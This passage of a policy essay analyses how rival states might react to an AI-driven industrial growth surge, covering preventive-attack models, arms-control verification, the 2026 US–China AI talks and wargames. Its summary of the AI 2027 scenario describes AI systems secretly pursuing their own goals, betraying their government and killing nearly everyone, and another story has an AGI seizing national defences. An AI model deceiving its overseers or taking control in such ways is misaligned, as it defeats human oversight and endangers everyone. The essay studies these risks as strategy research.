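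China may not want to attack. As Mueller points out, it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and rely on its own strength in applying technology. Sabotage would then delay the work China wanted to copy. In a reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who apparently worked on the MAIM paper describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage, since stealing a model narrows the gap between the two sides. In a growth surge, theft would narrow the gap in AI but not in industry.

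### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a state would use force over AGI. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables from a later version of the paper (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*): the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

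Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country's lead will last. A growth surge would meet the growth condition and could create a lasting lead, but the speed of the change is less certain. If energy production takes over four years to double the first time, as Binder calculates, a follower might reasonably hope to catch up in that time. Clark notes that slow adoption of AI would lower the risk for this reason.

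How well an attack would work depends on the target. If AGI requires enormous data centres, Burdette and Demelash want the leader to spread them out, harden them and build spare ones, so that no small group of sites is essential. Even without a security policy, a surging economy would spread out to some extent, because new plants would be built where there was land, power and ore.

An attack could provoke retaliation and risk a general war. During a surge, the attacker would also lose trade. A follower that bought its robots and machine tools from the leader would damage its own suppliers by attacking, and might turn the leader's other customers against it. Covert sabotage would do the attacker less harm, provided it stayed covert.

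The last variable covers both a belief that war is coming and an expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Britain tolerated the rise of the United States partly because it could accept American demands. A follower could learn almost nothing from growth figures about what the leader would demand, so it would probably rely on what it already thought of the leader.

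Burdette and Demelash consider the variables together and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They examine three scenarios and find a preventive attack relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the retitled version, reaches the same conclusion. The finding rests on political reasoning about a situation that has never occurred, so nobody can put a percentage on the probability with much confidence.

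The finding about monopolies reverses the usual picture of a desperate follower attacking the leader. This makes sense in a surge because a country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, has better means of attack, and faces a follower whose first few sites are still easy to find. A follower considering an attack on the leader would be weaker and less sure that it was necessary. In 2026 one analyst argued that the US government should, in some circumstances, consider striking Chinese data centres before China developed AGI, while taking account of the risk of a general war.

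### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Armed forces have already attacked data centres for other reasons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Amazon said that drones directly hit two facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from fire-fighting systems damaged some equipment. Amazon warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

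Services can recover before damaged buildings do. A bank with copies of its data in Europe can resume work there while builders repair the original site. But an AI developer that loses one of the world's largest data centres may find no other site with enough free capacity, although it can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

The attacks are good evidence that large data centres are hard to protect, even in countries with modern air defences, but poor evidence that a state would bomb one to stop AI progress. Iran was already in a conflict, the sites ran ordinary cloud services, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on American or Chinese soil would be a much bigger decision.

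Threats and sabotage also make heavy protection of data centres weaker evidence of a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to treat such protection as a sign of hostile intent. But since March 2026 any operator has had a commercial reason to protect its data centres, and insurers may well insist on it.

### From a few large sites to a whole economy

A project to train a new AI model might use one or a few large sites, while a country's total computing capacity is already more spread out. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of less than half a percent each. An attack could interrupt a particular project without greatly reducing the country's total capacity.

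Factories and power plants would be far more numerous. Suppose the leader's capacity doubles every T years and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If the rest keeps growing at the same rate, the leader returns to its old size after:

delay = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Destroying half the leader's capacity sets the leader back by one doubling time. As the surge speeds up, the doubling time falls from four years to one, and so does the delay. Growth also adds sites, so the same attack destroys a smaller share of them. The table assumes that all sites are the same size and that the attacker can destroy 20.

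| Sites | Doubling time | Share destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.3 years | 50% | 4.3 years |
| 200 | 2 years | 10% | Under 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 2% | 11 days |

The numbers of sites are invented, and real sites differ in importance. If many plants depend on one supplier, losing that supplier could delay them all for much longer than the formula would give. Robots that take their instructions from central data centres would also stop if those centres failed, so an economy with thousands of factories could still depend on a few dozen computing sites. But the leader might rebuild a lost plant faster than it first built it, because it would already have the design, the land and the power connection.

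An early attack would be less useful than the first row implies if the most important AI already exists when builders clear land for the factories. Destroying the data centre that trained it would slow its use, but copies would survive. The best time to stop the AI itself would be during training, when outsiders would know least about what it could do.

### Whether a closing opportunity encourages attacks on weak evidence

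A rival that waits learns more about whether it faces a real bid for dominance, but its attack becomes less effective. Let p be the probability that the bid is real, B the benefit of stopping it and C the cost of attacking. An attack succeeds with probability s₁ now and s₂ in a year. For simplicity, suppose that the rival will know the truth by then and will attack only if the bid is real. Attacking now is better than waiting if:

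p × (s₁ − s₂) × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is what the rival expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is what it expects to save by not attacking a harmless boom. The formula holds as long as a later attack would still be worth its cost. If it would not, the rival has to choose between attacking now and never attacking, and it attacks now if p × s₁ × B is greater than C. With B set at 100, some invented cases look like this:

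| Chance of success now | In a year | Cost of attacking | Attacking now pays if the probability of a real bid exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 60 | Never pays |
| 15% | 5% | 1 | 9% |

The first two rows differ only in how quickly the opportunity closes, and this difference halves the evidence the rival needs before attacking. In the earlier example, a sudden ban on exporting robots and AI raised the probability of a real bid from 5% to 39%. At 39%, a government in the second row would attack despite a 61% chance that the boom was harmless, while one in the first row would wait. Large building sites alone raised the probability only to about 6%, which is too low for an attack in any row.

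Cost matters at least as much as timing. The opportunity closes as fast in the third and fourth rows as in the second, but the higher cost makes the rival more cautious or rules out an attack. For a nuclear-armed leader, the true cost of an open strike would probably be well above 60, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's low rating for war.

The last row represents covert sabotage, which is cheap and usually fails. In this case, a rival would act on quite weak evidence and might attempt several operations in succession. Mueller warns governments against such operations unless they are prepared for discovery, because a small conflict can grow into a large one. A leader that uncovered the sabotage might also take over its AI companies, hide new sites and build faster. Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after Israel bombed Osirak in 1981. A rival that sabotaged an ordinary investment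 boom could provoke the bid for dominance it had feared.

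## Whether visibility leaves time to negotiate

A follower that sees a surge early could ask for a deal instead of planning sabotage or war. The deal would have to compensate the follower for the power it is losing, stop the leader from breaking its word once it is stronger, and let the follower check that the leader is complying. It would also have to be in place before the gap became too wide to bargain over. Visible construction sites and power plants help a lot with checking compliance and somewhat with reaching a deal in time, but they hardly help with compensating the follower or holding the leader to its word.

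### Checking a deal without exposing targets

Rivals could often save a great deal of money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom reach such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but what its inspectors see may also help it win a war.

In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. A "closed" deal relies on satellites and spies. In an "open" deal, the arming state also helps, for example by admitting inspectors. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the monitoring state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arms races and war, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished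 it. With δ as the discount factor, a closed deal is possible if:

δ × (λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is the most that a cheat could expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. A larger shift in power requires better monitoring. Suppose that δ is 0.9, the deal saves 1, and an attempt to arm costs 0.5 and works one time in five. If the new weapons would bring a gain of 5, the rival has to detect at least 31% of unsuccessful attempts. If they would bring a gain of 7, it has to detect at least 81%.

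Coe and Vaynman find that some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, even when one side could arm quickly and decisively and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a cheater gets no head start, so breaking the deal leaves both sides where they would have been without it. Until then, they save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. By their argument, the speed of a growth surge would not by itself rule out a deal.

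Inspections reveal much more than whether a country is complying with an agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because shipyards built them in the open over several years. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Checking for this would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stores were.

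Iraq faced a worse version of the problem in the 1990s. To confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

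The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Americans had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

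Power plants and data centres resemble battleships more than aircraft. A limit on their total capacity might need no inspectors, since outsiders would notice any large violation. Checking a limit on what the chips compute or what the robot factories make would require access to the buildings. Satellites already show where the sites are, but inspectors might also learn which ones the rest of the economy depends on and how much spare capacity exists, which would be very useful to a rival planning sabotage. Sealed electricity meters that reported only a site's total power use might work like the missile sensor, though they would not show what the power was for.

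### Payments, limits and hostages

Because of the commitment problem, the follower has to consider what it would keep if the leader broke its promises. If the leader had promised it a yearly share of the gains, the follower would keep only the money already paid. Such payments could put off a war while they continued, but they would not ease the commitment problem. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, partly in return for the nuclear powers' promise to hold disarmament talks. The United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each, and nobody can make them disarm.

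Factories on the follower's own soil are a better form of payment because the leader cannot easily take them back. In the earlier example, chances of winning follow output, and one of two equal economies doubles in a year. An attack is never worthwhile in that example if the leader's chance of winning stays at or below about 56%. The leader could keep it there by giving the follower a third of the year's new capacity. It would have to deliver the factories during the year, since a promise to deliver them later would be no more reliable than a promise of money. This would ease the commitment problem, but the leader would give up much of its advantage and probably some of its technology.

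The other side of the bargain could be a limit on the pace of growth. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 raised the question of pace for AI development, but slowing a whole economy would go much further. If the leader grew by 10% a year instead of doubling, the follower would have about four years to respond rather than seven months. But after three years, the leader would be only a sixth of the size it could have reached. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover sacrifices of this kind. They note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but might have harmed their economies too much.

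A limit on construction would also let AI keep improving on existing chips, so the leader might grow even faster once it abandoned the limit. Unless the follower caught up in the meantime, the limit would only delay the problem. A fixed ratio would deal with relative strength more directly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set British, American and Japanese battleship tonnage at 5:5:3. Under a similar ratio for power capacity or chips, the leader could grow as fast as it liked, provided it helped the follower keep up. That would work as long as the leader complied. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty, which expired two years later.

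Inspections can't enforce a limit, but they show the follower when the leader breaks it. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing power without their help. Such monitoring would make closed deals easier. The institute also wants a longer American lead, to give the United States more time and leverage, but a follower would fear a longer lead.

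Detecting a violation is useful only if a government then acts. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the US government usually hesitates to confront cheating because it wants to protect the agreement. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and it left the treaty in 2019. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in those five years. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) is more positive about the record and argues that verified agreements helped keep the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Those agreements had more time to work than they would during an AI growth surge, because nuclear arsenals took decades to build.

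The follower can punish a broken promise itself if it holds hostages, meaning supplies the leader depends on. It or its partners might threaten to cut off chipmaking machines or rare earths. This eases the commitment problem until the leader finds a substitute. A country also has good reason to end such dependence before anyone exploits it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States allowed it to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

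### RAND's model of acceleration and restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries racing to AGI would both be willing to hold back. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

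Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The table uses invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, which make the left side 16.

| What happens | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

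With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. With a cost of 30, each country does best to match its rival, whether the rival accelerates or holds back. Restraint is then stable as long as each can see that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

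Sharing the gains can also resolve the countries' dilemma. If the winner gave 20 of its 100 to the loser, the left side would fall from 16 to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. However, the model includes nothing that would make the winner share.

In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If AGI is probably far off, each country can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in reply. This works if both earn more per round by holding back than by both accelerating. In a growth surge, both would probably earn more by accelerating, because both economies would be growing fast. Deterrence is therefore less likely to work in a surge than in a race to AGI.

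Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical and assume that they agree about the risks. A leader already well ahead would have much less to gain from mutual restraint than its rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a later RAND model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that such risks could create conditions for cooperation. A leader might not agree to slow down until it saw fast growth as dangerous.

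### Strategies that rely less on agreement

Frelinger and Mueller intend their "AGI Rideout" strategy to keep the United States' long-term options open however AGI arrives, not to win the race or slow it. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The United States could build the resilience they recommend without China's agreement. A follower could do the same, and a country that expected to survive an attack could spend longer bargaining. But resilience would not compensate a follower for lost markets and influence, or stop it from falling further behind.

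Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM that combines restraint, assurance and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also use their own new capabilities with restraint and work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium" and compares it to the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War, which made a first strike pointless.

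Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. In a surge, a promise not to attack would also make the follower give up its best chance to resist while leaving the leader free to grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. That is plausible for the first few years of a surge, when the economy is still reorganising, but less so as doubling times shorten, because the follower can then no longer follow Mazarr's advice and keep up.

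### American and Chinese talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

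Before he left for China in November, Bessent said the channel would let each government promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes him on both points. He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Such a channel would do nothing about a real shift in power, but it could be useful in a surge. If a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

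Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's news agency, Xinhua, reported in more general terms that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentioned the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a strike or just approved what the software proposed.

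The understanding went further than the one Xi had reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country gave up any growth or computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions held back a rival that feared falling behind instead of compensating it.

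Trump's remarks suggest that a limit on growth would be hard to negotiate. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A limit on a growth surge would destroy that much value almost by definition. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". In RAND's model, a leader who believes this sees a very large difference between A and B, and will accelerate unless the shared dangers look even larger.

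### How long past negotiations took

The 2026 talks took about eight weeks to get from the announcement of the dialogue to the understanding in Shenzhen, which is quick by diplomatic standards. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on a hotline. Agreements that limit what countries build have usually taken longer. The table compares how long four of them took with two speeds of growth. One is doubling every year, and the other is Binder's path for the American economy, on which energy production doubles in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3.

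| Agreement | First talks to signature | Leader's growth with yearly doubling | Growth in energy production on Binder's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1921–22 | 3 months | 1.2 times | At most 4% |
| New START (nuclear weapons), 2009–10 | 1 year | 2 times | At most 17% |
| SALT I (nuclear missiles), 1969–72 | 2.5 years | 5.7 times | At most 50% |
| INF Treaty, 1980–87 | 7 years, with a break | 128 times | More than fourfold |

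Suppose again that the follower can bargain until the leader has grown by half, and that it needs a year to be sure of the surge. On Binder's path, this leaves about eighteen months for talks, which would have been enough to negotiate New START but not SALT I. With yearly doubling, the time to bargain would run out five months before the follower was sure. Early warning from construction could give the follower up to a year more in both cases, as long as new plants still took a year to build. With yearly doubling, that would leave at most seven months for talks, enough for only one of the four agreements, the Washington treaty, which took another eighteen months to come into force.

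The Washington negotiators were quick partly because they needed no inspections and partly because the Americans arrived with a list of ships to scrap. The INF negotiators were still arguing about inspections after settling which missiles to ban. SALT I had to wait for better satellites, and Coe and Vaynman find that a similar American proposal failed in 1964 because neither side could yet monitor the other well enough. The satellites needed to monitor a growth surge already exist, and governments could test electricity meters and draft inspection rules before they needed them.

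The two rivals would also find it easier to agree on limits while neither knew who would lead, because each might want protection against being left behind. But before a surge begins, there is no unusual growth to make talks seem urgent. Once construction shows who is ahead, the leader has less reason to accept limits.

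## Wargames and scenarios of rival reactions

No government has ever had to respond to an AI growth surge, so wargames and written scenarios are the nearest thing to a rehearsal. In a wargame, people play governments or companies and can make moves the designers never expected, whereas one group of writers chooses every move in a written scenario. Most of the published work of both kinds is about who gets AGI or superintelligence first, and very little of it covers what a rival would do while it watched another country's factories multiply.

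### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They invest in research, advance along a tree of future technologies and make policy, partly in secret, while facilitators decide the outcomes. In 2024 its designers reviewed 43 games played over four years.

Several patterns recurred. Racing made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team that could steal a rival's AI didn't have to develop its own. Unexpected crises could also change a game's course.

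The review relies on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and the people who assessed the game had also designed and run it. Some patterns may come from the rules. For example, teams will steal often if the designers make theft easy. The game is also about progress in AI rather than industrial growth, so it offers little evidence on how a team would react to a rival's new power plants.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

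RAND's exercises are much shorter. Rich Girven reports that in about a year his team ran 52 two-hour games with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, each based on one of nine AGI crises. The games totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each scenario is both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign of where AI may be heading. Someone playing the president's national security adviser leads the discussion as the players work out what the crisis means. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games in which the players formed the Principals Committee,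 the senior officials who advise the president on security, and had to recommend a response.

Some of the resulting proposals concern what governments can see. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring the spread of advanced AI, improving early warning of biological threats, and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Monitoring AI's spread might also help a government notice the start of a surge, though it would not cover factories.

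The format has two drawbacks for studying rivals' responses. All the players belong to one government, so the scenario's writers presumably decide what the rival does. The players also learn about the crisis at the start, so the games skip nearly all the detection lag. The games can show whether officials know what powers they have and who should use them, but not how long a sceptical cabinet would take to believe its analysts.

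### What the rivals learn in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a written scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. By August 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster.

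That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The table covers the rivals up to the end of 2027.

| Date in the story | What someone learns, and how | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The United States detects China's theft of an OpenBrain model | American cyberattacks do little damage, and both sides move forces near Taiwan |
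| August 2027 | China's last spy reports on OpenBrain's newest AI and its plans for the next one | Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and China's approaches about arms control fail |
| August 2027 | American officials realise how fast AI research has become | They ask the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres |
| October 2027 | The public reads a leaked memo about OpenBrain's AI | European leaders, China and others demand a pause |
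| November 2027 (race) | China finds itself three months behind | It offers large concessions for a pause, and the president refuses |
| December 2027 (slowdown) | China faces an American project with five times its computing power | It seeks a mutual slowdown and considers war, but talks fail |

In the scenario, China learns about OpenBrain's software almost entirely from spies. It steals the model in February in less than two hours, with about 25 servers each leaking a small piece. When the Americans improve their security and catch the last spy, China loses its best source just as the race speeds up. Rivals learn much less from construction. The scenario mentions that large data centres are hard to miss, but only as something that could help verify a treaty.

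Chips matter more in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. The US government forces OpenBrain's competitors to sell the company most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. American and Chinese AI are equally good at that point, but China fears falling behind because more chips will let the Americans improve their AI faster. This is the commitment problem with an asset that can be counted, although the shift comes from a legal order and requires no new buildings.

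Diplomats in the story have several ways to check a deal. Each side could rely on its spies and satellites, have inspectors confirm that the other's chips are off, or fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are computing. AI might also produce a lie detector that works on officials. But neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the technology, so they reach no deal.

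*AI 2027* assumes that the American and Chinese governments both understand the stakes early. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander writes that if everyone could see that the United States would reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider something as drastic as attacking American data centres. In the best case, the same foresight would give the two countries a chance to make a deal.

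### The two robot economies

Industrial growth takes off in 2028 in both countries and both endings. The two governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI plans the factories and directs human workers. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts by converting car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain plans to reach a million a month by the middle of the year.

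In the race ending of AI 2027, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. On their own, they would double their output in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens the doubling time.

In AI 2027, the United States and China each respond to the other's factories by building their own. In the slowdown ending, both announce their special economic zones in February 2028, so the response lag is practically zero. By then both have AI that is better than nearly all human advisers, and it gives both governments similar advice. A government with an eighteen-month lag would not have responded until August 2029, more than a year after the two sides make peace in the story. AI 2027 therefore describes two simultaneous surges and does not examine what happens when one major power surges and the other cannot respond in kind.

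AI 2027 gives only a few lines to the countries left behind. Russia resents the buildup and hints at "strategic countermeasures", some European leaders call for their own AI project, and other regions watch uneasily. Russia is closest to the follower in the bargaining models, because it has nuclear weapons but cannot keep up. A game that continued from February 2028 with a Russian team would be more informative about preventive war than another round between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

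### A treaty that enforces itself

In both endings, the American and Chinese AI systems address the commitment problem by designing a joint successor whose first priority is to enforce a treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips, with monitors to confirm it. In the slowdown ending they do this at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. If one side broke the deal when 30% of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as the other country, and that part would grow as the replacement continued.

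This would solve a problem that payments and limits on growth leave open, but only if governments could confirm what the new AI would do, which they can't in the story. In the race ending, both AI systems have secretly pursued their own goals. Their successor inherits those goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government, which signs a treaty without knowing its real terms.

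### How far to trust the story

Some of the story's near-term numbers can already be checked. It forecast that AI would use 38 GW of power worldwide in 2026. Scaling up from the sites in Epoch AI's database gives about 45 GW, if the remaining chips use power at a similar rate. The forecast was fairly close, but companies announce the investment plans behind this construction years ahead, so its accuracy doesn't test the story's guesses about what presidents and generals would do.

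The pace of AI progress in "AI 2027" also determines much of the story's politics. AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within about a year, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the change could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If it took five years, a rival eighteen months behind could respond before a third of that time had passed. They wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation and then, for the other ending, looked for a way people might stay in control, so having two endings does not imply that they are equally likely. They have since said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

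### Other written scenarios

The same team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes closer to separating AI progress from industrial growth. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year. The rivals therefore limit the part of the surge that is hard to see and let the visible part continue. That would make sense if both countries shared in the growth, but if only one did, the treaty would not address the other's main reason for fear.

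RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios about the broader balance of power. One factor is whether a few centralised projects or many separate ones develop AGI. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of the scenarios. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

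These scenarios help check whether a policy would work in very different futures. For example, a plan to monitor data centres would have to cover far more developers in "Cold War 2" than in "The New '90s". But the scenarios describe where the world might end up rather than how a rival interprets each month's evidence.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGI bring enormous wealth between 2028 and 2030, alongside preparations for war. Then the American AGI takes over the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes, and the two destroy each other along with most modern technology. The Chinese AGI tolerates two years of growth and strikes only after the American AGI takes control of the weapons, so its attack is pre-emptive rather than preventive. Zweibelson uses the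 story to introduce an argument about military thinking and does not present it as a forecast.

### What games are good for

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. This is the best reason to play a game instead of writing a scenario. A player with a different job or goal may try something the designers overlooked. Even a single game can be valuable, because one good example is enough to show that an option exists. Games also reveal confusion, such as two departments that each expect the other to call a foreign government after a data centre fails.

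Wargames are weak evidence of how likely an attack is. If four runs of a game pass without an attack, the true rate of attacks in that game could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. After 43 runs without an attack, it could still be as high as about 7%. These figures apply only to similar players under the same rules, and real leaders have more to lose, longer to think and voters to answer to.

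Designers can also determine the result without meaning to. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank 16 American warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his later moves. They continued because thousands of troops still had equipment to test, but the final American victory was weak evidence of how a war would go.

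The length of a turn matters especially in a wargame about a growth surge, because the leader keeps growing while rivals decide how to respond. A team might notice the surge in its first turn, debate it in the second and act in the third. If the leader doubles every year, it grows by about 40% between the first turn and the third when each turn lasts three months, and quadruples when each turn lasts a year. The designer's choice of turn length therefore changes how late the response comes, even if the players behave identically.

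The evidence on how players' backgrounds affect results is less direct. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American crisis games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that officials and other experts were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But in a 2015 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most American respondents approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. The comparison is rough, because answering a survey question takes far less thought than playing through a crisis and the survey came decades after the games, but it suggests that results from one group may not hold for another. This is an obvious weakness of any game about China's response that has no Chinese players.

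Some researchers run games as experiments, changing one thing at a time, as Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did in a 2023 study with 580 players. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and others that their own might be vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first, but confidence in their own hacking made them more aggressive towards the enemy's forces. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than one that was falling behind, though hacking a command system is very different from outgrowing a rival.

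### A game about visible growth

No published game appears to have made visible industrial growth its main question. One that did could use the same method and vary four things:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's doubling time | 4 years | 1 year |
| Time to build a large plant | 18 months | 3 months |
| Rival's information | Images, trade data and full statistics | Images only |
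| The truth about the growth | A bid for dominance | A commercial boom |

There are 16 combinations. The last row is the most important, because without it players would soon learn that every surge is a threat, and the game could not measure false alarms. China should lead in half of the games, to check whether players are reacting to growth or to a particular country.

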